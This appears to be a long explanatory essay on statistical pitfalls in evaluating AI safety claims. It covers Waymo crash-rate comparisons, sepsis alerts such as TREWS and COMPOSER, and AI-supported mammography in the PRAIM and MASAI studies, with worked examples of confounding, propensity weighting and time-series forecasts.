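In July 2026, a study seemed to show that comparing Waymo with professional drivers reversed the result for the worst crashes. The study came from Open Plans, a group that campaigns to reduce driving in New York, and a Hunter College research programme led by Sam Schwartz, a former city traffic commissioner. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* justified the comparison on the grounds that robotaxis would replace the drivers of Ubers, Lyfts and yellow taxis, who were 14 times safer than the city's average driver. Waymo had 67% fewer injury crashes per mile than these professionals, but its rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone was 1.5 times theirs, and more than three times theirs in the San Francisco Bay Area.

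The table shows the counts and intervals from a City Journal article defending Waymo. The Bay Area count and mileage are calculated from the published interval.

| | Serious or fatal crashes | Miles | Crashes per million miles | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo, all cities | 3 | 220 million | 0.014 | 0.003 to 0.040 |
| Waymo, Bay Area | 2 | about 67 million | 0.030 | 0.004 to 0.108 |
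| New York for-hire vehicles | 16 | 1.75 billion | 0.009 | 0.005 to 0.015 |

Waymo drove 11% of the combined miles in the first and third rows, so at equal risk it would have had about two of the 19 crashes. It had three. At equal risk, three or more would occur about 36% of the time, and the ratio of 1.5 has an interval from 0.3 to 5.2. The paper acknowledged that its data could not rule out a comparable rate, but it still described Waymo's rate as "significantly higher", and the news coverage repeated the claim.

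The larger mistake was in the count of 16 serious crashes for the for-hire fleet. City Journal, crediting Jonathan Nolan, explained that the citywide and for-hire figures came from different agencies with different definitions. The citywide count of 3,188 serious crashes used a broad category that includes concussions and fractures. The Taxi and Limousine Commission, which licenses for-hire drivers, counts only "critical" injuries, those that threaten life or are likely to cause long-term disability. The citywide data had about 13 serious crashes for every fatal one, while the for-hire fleet had 16 serious crashes and 15 fatal ones, an implausibly low ratio of about one to one.

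Another warning sign was in the paper's own results. Uber and Lyft drivers had slightly more injury crashes per mile than the city's drivers in general, and yellow taxi drivers had even more. Drivers with an ordinary rate of injury crashes are unlikely to have one-fourteenth the usual rate of serious ones.

City Journal estimated a corrected count by assuming that for-hire vehicles had the same ratio of serious to fatal crashes as the whole city. That gives about 190 serious crashes, or 0.11 per million miles, eight times Waymo's rate. This estimate is also rough, because it scales up from only 15 fatal crashes.

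The three Waymo crashes were also disputed. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) reports that in one of them, an empty Waymo was waiting at a red light in San Francisco when a Tesla drove into the line of stopped cars at 98 miles per hour. The Tesla killed someone in another car, which then bumped the Waymo. The robotaxi was not to blame, but deleting the crash would create a new bias, because the for-hire count presumably also includes crashes that the professional driver did nothing to cause. Counting only at-fault crashes would require judging fault the same way for both groups, and New York's published figures did not include a judgment of fault. In *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026), Waymo's spokesman made a different objection, cautioning against extrapolating the company's record from one place to another.

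The authors withdrew the safety analysis within days, Vital City reported. They cited "data discrepancies" in the city's records of serious for-hire crashes, along with the agencies' definitions of such crashes, according to a note Gothamist added at the top of Nessen's (2026) article, *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*. Waymo had pointed out the flaws, according to the article. The revised report, released a few weeks after the original, put Waymo 62% below the city's for-hire vehicles for injury crashes and 87% below them for serious and fatal ones.

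Changing the count of serious for-hire crashes was enough to change the result from Waymo having 1.5 times as many serious crashes as for-hire drivers to having 87% fewer. If Waymo's rate and both mileage totals stayed the same, the new result implies about 180 serious for-hire crashes instead of 16, which is close to City Journal's estimate. Professional drivers' rate would then be near that of the city's other drivers, which greatly weakens the claim that professionals are 14 times safer than average.

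The revised 87% reduction calls for much of the same caution as the original 1.5. It still depends on three Waymo crashes, so chance alone means the true reduction could be from about 62% to 97%. It also compares Waymo's driving in cities such as Phoenix and San Francisco with taxi driving in New York, where speed limits are lower. Waymo's objection to extrapolating between places applies equally when the result favours Waymo. Schwartz told Nessen that robotaxis would at some point be clearly safer than professional drivers, and that he still believes professionals crash less per mile than other people.

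Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* still recommends a comparison with professional drivers after the retraction. Its current page describes Waymo's preliminary record as "encouraging" and recommends that lawmakers make companies compare themselves with for-hire drivers before getting a licence. This comparison would work only if the city first settled on one definition of a serious injury. Vital City and City Journal, which both support robotaxis in New York, also want the city to standardize its definitions.

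### What a sample of crashes can't show

The New York study had mileage for both fleets, but most robotaxi companies publish none, so some researchers work with crash records alone. The best-known example is a matched case-control study by Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), summarized in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*. It matched 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance, from California and federal reports, with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles from California's crash database, based on the conditions in which the crashes happened. The study estimated that automated vehicles were less likely to crash than human-driven ones in most scenarios, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as likely when turning.

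Epidemiologists use case-control studies to find causes of disease by comparing sick people with healthy people from the same population. The healthy group shows how common an exposure such as smoking is among people in general. In a crash study, the equivalent group would be vehicles that drove through the same places without crashing. Both of Abdel-Aty and Ding's groups had crashed, so the sample doesn't show how much either group drove. If the automated vehicles had driven ten times as many miles and had the same 2,100 crashes, their crash rate would be a tenth as high, but the sample would be identical.

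The dawn and dusk result has the same problem. In this invented example, robotaxis crash half as often per mile as humans in every condition, but drive a larger share of their miles at dawn and dusk.

| | Dawn and dusk | Other hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human miles (millions) | 10 | 90 |
| Human crashes | 40 | 180 |
| Human crashes per million miles | 4 | 2 |
| Robotaxi miles (millions) | 4 | 6 |
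| Robotaxi crashes | 8 | 6 |
| Robotaxi crashes per million miles | 2 | 1 |

A researcher who has only the crashes can compare their mix. Robotaxis had 8 crashes at dawn and dusk for every 6 at other times, and humans had 40 for every 180. Dividing 8/6 by 40/180 gives an odds ratio of 6, even though the robotaxis were twice as safe at every hour. In general:

odds ratio from crashes = (rate ratio at dusk / rate ratio at other times) × (robotaxi odds of driving at dusk / human odds of driving at dusk)

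The first term compares the robotaxi's advantage at dusk with its advantage at other times, and the second compares how much the two groups drive at dusk. Crash records do not contain the two terms separately.

Even when exposure is the same, a high odds ratio doesn't mean a high crash rate. By Waymo's own figures, its injury crashes over 271.3 million miles include 88 rear-end collisions and about 94 other crashes, where human drivers would have had 169 and about 854. The odds ratio for rear-end collisions is therefore (88/94) / (169/854), or 4.7, even though Waymo had 48% fewer of them than human drivers would have had. The ratio is high because the reduction in other crashes was much larger.

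So a regulator can't conclude from the 5.25 figure that automated vehicles are dangerous at dusk. The sample also mixes fully automated cars with cars that have driver-assistance systems, which drivers switch on when they choose.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* also compares the mix of crashes, not their rates. Looking only at driverless cars, Jang found that crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path were 0.23 to 0.46 times as large a share of robotaxi crashes as of human ones. This seems to contradict the earlier study's 1.98 for turning, but Jang argues that the two aren't directly comparable because that study combined different kinds of turn and included cars with driver assistance.

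### Using struck cars in place of miles

Quasi-induced exposure estimates something like a crash rate from crash records when mileage data are missing. It assumes that vehicles struck in rear-end collisions are roughly a random sample of traffic, so a group of vehicles gets struck in proportion to how much it drives. The number of times a group was struck can then stand in for its mileage.

Suppose a group drives m miles, strikes other vehicles at a rate of s per mile, and gets struck at a rate of t per mile. Then:

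times it struck / times it was struck = (s × m) / (t × m) = s / t

The mileage cancels out of s / t. Among human drivers the ratio is 1, since each collision between two of them has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle. If robotaxis are struck as often per mile as human drivers are, so that t is the same for both, then their s / t equals the rate at which they strike other vehicles divided by the rate for human drivers.

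Jang applied this to rear-end crashes of driverless robotaxis from 2021 to 2024 that involved a tow, an airbag deployment or a clear injury. The ratio of crashes in which the robotaxi struck another vehicle to those in which it was struck was 0.121, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.23. If the assumption holds, robotaxis ran into the vehicle ahead 88% less often per mile than people do. Other severity criteria gave ratios between 0.077 and 0.150.

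The assumption would most obviously fail if robotaxis braked in ways that surprised the driver behind. If they were struck twice as often per mile as human drivers, their true striking rate would be 0.24 times the human one instead of 0.12. Jang checked for this by looking at how often the robotaxi was standing still when a rear-end crash happened. It was stationary in 52% of cases, compared with 65% for human-driven vehicles, and Jang concluded that the data did not show the bias. This is weak evidence against the bias, because a car that has just braked hard may still be rolling when it is hit, so sudden braking might produce a lower share of stationary cars.

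Mileage gives a better check, at least for Waymo. In the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's s was 0.09 times the human rate and its t, less certainly, 0.60 times, so quasi-induced exposure should give 0.09 / 0.60 = 0.15, which is at the edge of Jang's range. The assumption does seem to be wrong for Waymo, but the error makes the method understate Waymo's advantage. Both studies use the same federal crash reports, so their agreement is better evidence for the method than for the accuracy of the reports.

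This check is impossible for companies that keep their mileage private, though the method would be most useful for them. Jang's ratio is 0.143 when Waymo, the dominant operator, is excluded, but the interval runs from 0 to 0.45. If the remaining companies' cars were struck twice as often per mile as human-driven cars, the upper end would rise to 0.9, almost no improvement on human driving.

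## Matched comparisons when clinicians choose whether to use AI

Crash researchers often have too few miles of driving to study, but hospital researchers rarely lack data, because hospitals keep records of every patient, including those for whom nobody used the AI. These records seldom show why a clinician used a tool for one patient and not another, and the choice often depends on how ill the patient looked. Researchers usually deal with this by comparing patients for whom clinicians used the AI with similar patients for whom they didn't, where the records suggest that both were equally likely to get it.

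### The propensity score

The propensity score is the probability that a case gets the AI, given its recorded characteristics X:

e(X) = P(A = 1 | X)

Researchers use a model to estimate each case's propensity score, which is its probability of getting the AI, from characteristics such as the patient's age, blood pressure and ward. Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin, who introduced the score in 1983, proved that if the AI and non-AI groups are comparable among cases with the same characteristics, they are also comparable among cases with the same score. This makes matching much easier, because twenty yes-or-no characteristics have about a million combinations, most of which contain no patients, while the score is one number between 0 and 1.

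In this invented example, staff use an AI tool for 20% of mildly ill patients and 80% of severely ill ones. The tool lowers the death rate by a fifth in both groups.

| | Mildly ill | Severely ill | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Propensity score | 0.2 | 0.8 | |
| Deaths with the AI | 8 of 200 (4%) | 128 of 800 (16%) | 136 of 1,000 (13.6%) |
| Deaths without the AI | 40 of 800 (5%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 80 of 1,000 (8.0%) |
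| Weight of a patient with the AI, 1 / e | 5 | 1.25 | |
| Weight of a patient without it, 1 / (1 − e) | 1.25 | 5 | |
| Weighted deaths with the AI | 40 of 1,000 | 160 of 1,000 | 200 of 2,000 (10.0%) |
| Weighted deaths without the AI | 50 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 | 250 of 2,000 (12.5%) |

In the raw figures, there are 70% more deaths with the AI. Weighting counts each patient more heavily the less likely they were to end up in their group, which makes each group resemble the whole hospital. The weighted death rate is 10.0% with the AI and 12.5% without it, which matches the true 20% reduction.

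Matching instead pairs each AI patient with a non-AI patient who has nearly the same score and compares their outcomes. In the example, 800 severely ill patients had the AI and only 200 did not, so the researcher would have to use each of the 200 four times or drop 600 of the 800.

Weights can also become extreme. If staff used the tool for 99% of some type of patient, each such patient treated without it would count 100 times, and a single unusual death could swing the result. Overlap weighting avoids this by giving each AI case a weight of 1 − e and each non-AI case a weight of e, where e is the estimated probability that the case would get the AI. Cases that almost always or almost never got the AI then count very little, and the estimand becomes the effect among cases that could easily have gone either way.

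### When the reason for using a tool predicts the outcome

Epidemiologists call the problem in the table confounding by indication. It occurs when the reason for using a treatment or tool is linked to the outcome. For example, doctors give strong drugs to very ill patients, who die more often, so a naive comparison makes the drugs look harmful.

The propensity score fixes this only if the records include the reason for using the tool. If the hospital in the example had not recorded severity, every patient would have had the same score of 0.5 and the same weight, and the analysis would have shown 70% more deaths. A nurse's impression that a patient looks wrong can influence who gets the tool without being recorded.

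The bias can also favour the tool if clinicians skip it when they are overwhelmed or reserve it for cases they find easy. A researcher who doesn't know the direction of the bias can't say whether the true effect is larger or smaller than the estimate.

### TREWS, a sepsis alert that clinicians confirm

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), used at Johns Hopkins, continuously scores patients for sepsis from their electronic records. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes an evaluation in two academic and three community hospitals. Over two years, TREWS screened 469,419 hospital encounters and issued 31,591 alerts. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, and for 73% they did so within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

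Roy Adams and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the TREWS alert system had flagged before anybody started antibiotics. They compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert no clinician confirmed in that time, adjusting for how patients presented and how ill they were. The death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower in the promptly confirmed group (confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%, according to the summary in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*. These figures imply adjusted death rates of about 14.3% with prompt confirmation and 17.6% without it.

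All 6,877 patients were in hospitals that had TREWS, and all of them had an alert. The study therefore estimates the value of responding promptly to an alert, which differs from the value of installing one. Without TREWS, doctors would have recognised sepsis in many of these patients anyway, some of them just as fast. If a prompt response saves 3.3 lives per hundred patients, and saves as many among the patients whose care the alert speeds up, then:

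lives saved per 100 flagged patients = 3.3 × (share confirmed promptly with the alert − share recognised as promptly without it)

If clinicians confirm 70% of these alerts within three hours and would have recognised 50% of the patients as quickly unaided, the alert saves 0.7 lives per hundred flagged patients, about a fifth of the published figure. The estimate falls to zero if they would have recognised 70% unaided.

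The comparison also leaves out patients whom a hospital would want to count, including the 18% of septic patients TREWS missed. Clinicians evaluated and did not confirm about 17,400 alerts. Because the comparison includes only people with sepsis, it can't detect any harm those patients suffered from distraction or needless tests.

Summaries of the study can easily lose this distinction. Hadweh, Niset and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, first describe the result as a comparison of alerts that clinicians did and did not act on. Later in the same section, they compare TREWS with "conventional methods" and associate it with a 20% relative reduction in sepsis deaths. A hospital manager who read only the second passage would expect nearly a fifth fewer sepsis deaths after buying the system, but the study doesn't support that expectation.

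### What could make prompt confirmation look better than it is

The 3.3 points may be wrong even as an estimate of the value of a prompt response. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* gives the example of a patient whose care team is small or overwhelmed. Such a team is slow to open the alert and slow to provide other care, so its patients would do worse with or without TREWS. Adjusting for severity scores doesn't remove this difference in staffing, because the scores describe only the patient.

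Symptoms can also bias the comparison. Clinicians quickly confirm alerts for patients with a high fever and an obvious infection, but patients who are only confused and weak may wait hours for the right diagnosis and may be harder to save for other reasons. This difference would exaggerate the benefit of confirming. However, clinicians may rush to the patients who look closest to death, which would hide some of the benefit. Confirmation may also prompt tests and treatment that bring mild cases into the sepsis count, the relabelling problem described earlier.

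Patients whose alerts were confirmed can have a lower death rate than the others even when confirmation has no effect. Clinicians normally confirm an alert while the patient is alive, so a patient who dies in the first hour tends to be counted as unconfirmed, even if staff would have confirmed the alert later. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. Suppose 150 of 1,000 flagged patients die and prompt confirmation makes no difference. Ten die within three hours, before their alerts are confirmed, and clinicians promptly confirm 70% of the other 990 alerts. The death rate is then 14.1% in the confirmed group and 16.9% in the unconfirmed group, a gap of 2.8 points. With three early deaths instead of ten, the gap is 0.8 points. Researchers can avoid this bias by starting follow-up three hours after the alert for every patient and excluding those who died or went home before then.

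Adams and colleagues call their result an association. Adams, who works on causal inference, told Freethink that a broad team of experts had tried to control for as many factors as possible. That is a reasonable answer to the worry about severity, which hospital records describe in detail, but a weaker one for overloaded staff or puzzling symptoms, which they describe badly. A quick response could plausibly save lives through early antibiotics, so some of the 3.3 points is probably real, but the study can't show how much.

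### PRAIM, where radiologists saw the AI's opinion first

Germany's breast screening programme invites women aged 50 to 69. Two radiologists read each set of images independently. If either finds something suspicious, they hold a consensus conference to decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of an AI system called Vara MG that covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

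The software tags the least suspicious examinations as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. If a radiologist judges an examination normal but the AI rates it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alerts the radiologist and marks the suspicious region. Radiologists could read each examination in either the AI-supported viewer or their usual one. Eisemann and colleagues counted an examination in the AI group if at least one of its two readers had submitted the report with the AI viewer, which put 260,739 women in the AI group and 201,079 in the control group.

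Partway through the study, the researchers learned from radiologists and the vendor that some readers were choosing their viewer after seeing the AI's tag. These radiologists read the "normal" examinations in the AI viewer, then switched to their old software for the rest. They switched because the AI viewer at first lacked a feature for zooming all four images at once, which helps with difficult cases, and because annotations made in different viewers were awkward to display together at a consensus conference.

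The AI group had a higher share of easy examinations. The AI had tagged 59.4% of that group's examinations as normal, against 53.3% in the control group. Radiologists found cancer in about one in 5,800 examinations tagged normal and one in 70 of the rest. The table splits the published counts by tag.

| AI's tag | Examinations with AI support | Cancers found per 1,000 | Examinations without AI support | Cancers found per 1,000 |
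| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 154,891 | 0.13 | 107,164 | 0.23 |
| Not normal | 105,848 | 15.7 | 93,915 | 12.5 |
| All | 260,739 | 6.4 | 201,079 | 6.0 |

Overall, the AI group's detection rate was only 8% higher than that of the group without AI. But radiologists without AI would have found about 5.2 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group's mix of examinations, and the AI group's rate of 6.4 is 23% higher than that. The mix factor, calculated the same way as for robotaxis, is 0.87.

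The top row of the table shows a small loss for the AI group. Radiologists using the AI viewer found 20 cancers among the examinations tagged normal, but would have found 36 at the control group's rate. They may have looked less carefully at images that the software had already cleared. The difference could also be chance, since the numbers are small, and radiologists may have opened some of these examinations in the old viewer because something bothered them. The AI group's gain on the other examinations was far larger, about 330 cancers.

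### The adjustment and its limits

Eisemann and colleagues had to replace their original analysis plan. They simulated the selection problem, tried several statistical methods on it, and kept the only one that gave unbiased results with enough statistical power. That method was overlap weighting on a propensity score based on the AI's tag (normal or not) and the reader set, meaning the combination of radiologists who read the examination. Inverse weights would have been extreme because some reader sets almost always used the AI viewer and others hardly ever did.

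After weighting, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Adding age, breast density, screening round and whether a third radiologist had supervised left the estimate at 17.6%. Adjusting for each radiologist individually gave 19.0%.

The adjustment matters even more for recalls. Before weighting, radiologists recalled 16% more women in the AI group (44.5 per 1,000, against 38.4). After weighting, they recalled 2.5% fewer (37.4 against 38.3), probably because the readers who used the AI for nearly everything also recalled more women, and overlap weighting gives those readers little influence. The claim that AI found more cancers without more recalls therefore depends on the weighting.

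Some bias may remain because the tag has only two values, although the AI's underlying score runs from 0 to 1. "Not normal" includes both slightly unclear images and obvious tumours. If no examination was both tagged normal and suspicious enough for the safety net, 3.7% of the AI group's "not normal" examinations were that suspicious, compared with 3.3% of the control group's. If such examinations contained half of all cancers, this difference alone would have raised the AI group's detection rate by about 6%. Weighting by reader set may remove some of this bias. The researchers have published their anonymised data, so it should be possible to test a finer adjustment.

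They also ran a placebo test, simulating an intervention with no effect, and estimated a difference of 0.8%. They concluded that no confounding remained. That conclusion is too strong, because the interval, −9.9% to +11.6%, doesn't rule out a bias of several points. A simulated placebo can also reproduce only the selection that researchers know about.

The safety net gives some evidence that doesn't depend on weighting. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of its alerts, and 204 of those women turned out to have breast cancer. That is 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, most of the adjusted difference of 1.0. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, but this is true only where the other radiologist had also judged the images normal. For more than half of the AI group, only one of the two readers was using the AI, so 204 is an upper limit on the number that would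 have been missed.

### MASAI, the randomized comparison

Radiologists in Sweden's MASAI trial could not choose when to use AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. After a woman's images were taken, the image archive randomly assigned them to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's images they would read. A radiologist's enthusiasm for AI therefore could not affect which women got it, and nobody could sort the easy images into one group.

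The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination scoring up to 9, and two read each of the rest. The trial randomized 105,934 women, and only 172 others declined to take part. The software failed on 342 examinations, but the researchers still counted them in the AI group, as an intention-to-treat analysis requires.

| | PRAIM (radiologists chose, adjusted) | MASAI (randomized) |
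| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found per 1,000 with AI and without | 6.7 and 5.7 | 6.4 and 5.0 |
| Change in all cancers found | +18% (+6% to +31%) | +29% (+9% to +51%) |
| Change in invasive cancers found | +8% (−4% to +21%) | +24% (+4% to +48%) |
| Change in in situ cancers found | +68% (+30% to +117%) | +51% (+3% to +119%) |
| Change in women recalled | −2.5% (−6.5% to +1.7%) | +8% (−1% to +17%) |

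In situ cancers are abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts or lobules where they began.

Both studies found that AI support increased cancer detection at screening. Selection can't explain the increase in MASAI, so it is unlikely to explain the whole German result. The agreement is much weaker evidence that PRAIM's weighting got the size of the effect right. MASAI's interval starts at 9%, so it only just excludes the unadjusted German figure of 8%. Chance also affects MASAI's own estimate, which was about 20% among the first 80,033 women, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*.

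The two studies also used AI differently: MASAI used it to decide how many radiologists read each image, while PRAIM kept two readers throughout. The true effects may differ, so even a perfect adjustment might not reproduce MASAI's result. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, pooled MASAI with two other prospective studies and got a detection ratio of 1.13 (0.83 to 1.55), but advised against using the pooled figure because the studies were designed to answer different questions. One of the other two, ScreenTrustCAD, replaced one of two radiologists with AI and found only 4% more cancers.

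### More cancers found, and whether fewer women are harmed

Detecting a cancer helps a woman only if earlier treatment works better than later treatment would have. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms. Finding one of these is overdiagnosis, and it leads to surgery or radiotherapy that does the patient no good. Useful detections and overdiagnosis both raise the detection rate, so it can't measure a safety effect.

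Some of PRAIM's results are concerning. The AI group had one extra cancer per 1,000 women, but about 0.6 of that increase was in situ cancers, and the increase in invasive cancers (0.4) was compatible with zero. The AI group also had 29% fewer invasive cancers of the most aggressive grade (interval 48% to 1% fewer). Using AI to read a scan can't change a tumour's grade, so either radiologists using AI missed some aggressive tumours, the difference is due to chance, or radiologists had moved the most obvious cases to the old viewer and the adjustment did not fully correct for this.

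MASAI is more reassuring about the kind of cancer found. When its interim results came out, one expert told the Science Media Centre that knowing the grades and subtypes of the detected cancers would help settle fears of overdiagnosis. The later paper reported that of 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, mostly small and not yet in the lymph nodes. Of the 23 extra in situ cancers, 12 were high-grade and none were low-grade. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, takes this as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis. The grades support that view, but small size and clear lymph nodes support it less, because an overdiagnosed invasive cancer would usually have those features too.

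A better outcome to measure is interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after screening has missed them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives MASAI's final results. The numbers of interval cancers in the table are calculated from the rates in that paper.

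| | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers | 420 | 355 |
| Share found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, is statistically significant, but it doesn't show a benefit to patients, because overdiagnosed cancers count as successes. If the AI had found the same 338 cancers and prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%, which is more than two-thirds of the improvement.

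The AI group also had 65 more cancers in total, although randomization should have given both groups about the same number. Some of these must have been found early, when they would otherwise have been found at the next screening or later, and some may be overdiagnosed. If most were found early, the AI group should have fewer cancers in later screening rounds.

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the confidence interval for the ratio of 0.88 runs from 0.65 to 1.18. Fewer of them were invasive (75 with AI against 89 without) or larger than two centimetres (38 against 48), which suggests a benefit but doesn't establish one. The trial aimed to show that AI support was not much worse, with a limit of 20% more interval cancers. It met that aim while cutting the number of readings by 44%, which is a useful safety result for a screening service short of radiologists.

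At the Swedish rates, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group to show that a 12% reduction is real, eleven times as many as MASAI had per group. England launched a screening trial of nearly 700,000 women in November 2026, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). If its organisers split the women evenly between AI and standard reading, the trial would have slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting a reduction of that size. Deaths from breast cancer are rarer than interval cancers and come years later.

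## Before-and-after studies and difference-in-differences in hospitals

When a hospital turns on an alert for every patient, there are no untreated patients to match with treated ones. The closest comparison is the same hospital before the alert, so researchers have to separate the alert's effect from everything else that changed in the meantime. The study of COMPOSER, the sepsis alert at UC San Diego, shows how much the estimated effect can depend on how they do this.

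### COMPOSER and its forecast

Boussina and colleagues studied 5,065 sepsis patients from January 2021 until the alert went live on December 7, 2022, and 1,152 from the five months after. They calculated the monthly sepsis death rate and fitted a Bayesian structural time-series model to the months before the alert. Such a model treats the rate as a slowly moving trend plus the influence of recorded factors, here season, patient volume, age, sex, other illnesses, severity, COVID-19 infection and which of the two emergency departments treated the patient. They used the model's forecast for the five months with the alert as the counterfactual.

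The observed death rate fell from 10.3% to 9.5%, a drop of 0.8 percentage points. The reported effect is 1.9 points because it compares 9.5% with a forecast of 11.4%. More than half of the effect (1.1 points) is therefore a forecast rise, from 10.3% to 11.4%, that did not happen.

The raw fall could easily be due to chance. The published rates correspond to about 522 deaths among the 5,065 earlier patients and 109 among the 1,152 later ones. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of 2.7 percentage points to a rise of 1.0. If the underlying death rate had not changed, a difference at least this large would occur about 40% of the time.

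The forecast moves the result to the edge of statistical significance. At a death rate of 11.4%, 1,152 patients would have about 131 deaths, and the count would usually fall between 110 and 152 by chance. The hospitals had about 109. This chance variation alone amounts to 1.8 percentage points either way, but the published interval for the forecast, 9.8% to 13.0%, extends only 1.6. It should extend more than 1.8, because it should also allow for errors in the forecast. A margin of error of 0.6 points in the forecast would bring zero effect inside the interval.

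### One winter, no control group and one hospital out of two

The five months with the alert ran from December to April, and sepsis patients die more often in winter, so predicting some rise in mortality was reasonable. The size of the rise was hard to estimate because the model had only 23 full months of data to learn from, which included one December and two of each month from January to April, all during the pandemic.

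Honeyford, Timney and colleagues (2025), in *Digital innovation in healthcare*, found that the odds of death for patients with serious infections were 10% to 17% higher in winter at three English hospital groups. If San Diego had the same seasonal pattern, its expected death rate for those five months would have been about 10.7% to 11.0%. The alert's effect would then be 1.2 to 1.5 percentage points instead of 1.9, and with 1,152 patients, neither end of that range could be distinguished from chance. This comparison is approximate because the English patients had a lower death rate to begin with.

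A concurrent control group would have settled much of this. Google researchers developed the forecasting method to measure advertising campaigns, where an analyst can often use sales in a market that never saw the advertisement. If sales rise in both places, the model excludes the shared rise from the advertisement's estimated effect. UC San Diego had no such comparison because all its emergency departments used the alert. The model could adjust for patients' recorded characteristics, but it would have counted the effect of a new treatment habit or a milder strain of influenza as part of the alert's effect.

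The death rate fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, the "safety net" hospital, which serves many patients with little or no insurance. Kwong, Nickel and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems* that patients at the other hospital, which takes the most complex cases, had so many other illnesses that faster treatment may not have been enough to save them. That is possible, but splitting a small study in two often gives a significant result in one half and not the other, even when the true effect is the same in both. A change in staffing at the safety-net hospital that winter would also produce this pattern.

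Boussina and colleagues defend their result by noting that patients were similar before and after. The median severity score was 2 in both periods, and the share on a ventilator was 16.8% before and 16.1% after. This similarity supports the raw comparison, but it makes the predicted rise harder to explain, because sicker patients cannot have caused it. The paper also reports that the departments ran no other quality-improvement projects during those months. That removes one rival explanation, but the season or the end of the pandemic could still have contributed to the result.

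Their third argument is that the alert plausibly worked by speeding up treatment. The share of patients who received the full set of recommended early treatments was 53.4%, compared with a forecast of 48.4%. Patients also got antibiotics sooner when nurses answered the alert by saying they would notify a doctor immediately. The antibiotic finding has the same weakness as the TREWS comparison, since the most obvious cases may get the quickest responses.

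The first finding is better evidence that something changed, but the change looks too small to explain the estimated effect. Five points is about 58 patients. By the study's estimate the alert saved 22 lives, so the alert would have had to save more than one in three of those 58 patients. Timely antibiotic use improved by 1.8 points, or about 21 patients. The alert may have helped in ways these measures miss, for example by getting antibiotics to some patients in one hour instead of two and a half. Even so, the process figures fit a smaller effect better than one of 1.9 points.

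### Interrupted time series

The COMPOSER study is a variant of the interrupted time series, a design that uses the trend before a change to predict what would have followed. The simplest version is a regression on monthly data:

death rate in month t = a + b × t + c × (1 if the alert is on) + d × (months since the alert went on)

Here b is the old trend, c is the sudden jump when the alert arrives, and d is the change in slope afterwards. A simple before-and-after comparison includes the old trend in the alert's estimated effect. If the death rate was already falling by half a percentage point a year, comparing the average for the two years before the alert with the average for the two years after would show a one-point drop even if the alert did nothing.

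Honeyford and colleagues applied the design to four NHS trusts, organisations that each run several English hospitals, with records from 2010 to 2020. Their screening tools used fixed rules rather than machine learning, but the statistical problem is the same. To limit the relabelling problem, they counted everyone admitted with a bacterial infection that can cause sepsis, whether or not a doctor had diagnosed it. Before adjustment, the odds of death were 5% to 12% lower after the tools were introduced. The table shows the sudden change after adjusting for existing trends and the mix of patients.

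| Trust | What it introduced | Odds of death, relative to the old trend (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Paper sepsis checklist, 2016 | 0.93 (0.82 to 1.05) |
| B | Digital sepsis alert, 2016 | 0.96 (0.88 to 1.05) |
| C | Digital sepsis alert, 2017 | 0.83 (0.75 to 0.91) |
| D | Electronic records with no sepsis tool, 2019 | 1.27 (1.01 to 1.61) |

Only Trust C still shows a clear overall benefit (17% in the paper's table, 14% in its text). The researchers also found signs of a benefit among older patients at the other two trusts with tools.

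Trust D's result is the best guide to how reliable the method is. A records system without a sepsis alert appeared to raise the odds of death there by 27%. Honeyford and colleagues think this was caused by changes in how hospitals recorded and coded patients, and they are probably right. But if recording changes can produce a false effect of 27% at one trust, they could produce a false effect of 17% at another. The researchers also looked at patients with stomach bleeding, whom a sepsis tool shouldn't affect, and found no significant fall in their deaths. This is some evidence against a general improvement in care, although the group was much smaller, so a modest fall would be hard to detect.

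### Difference-in-differences

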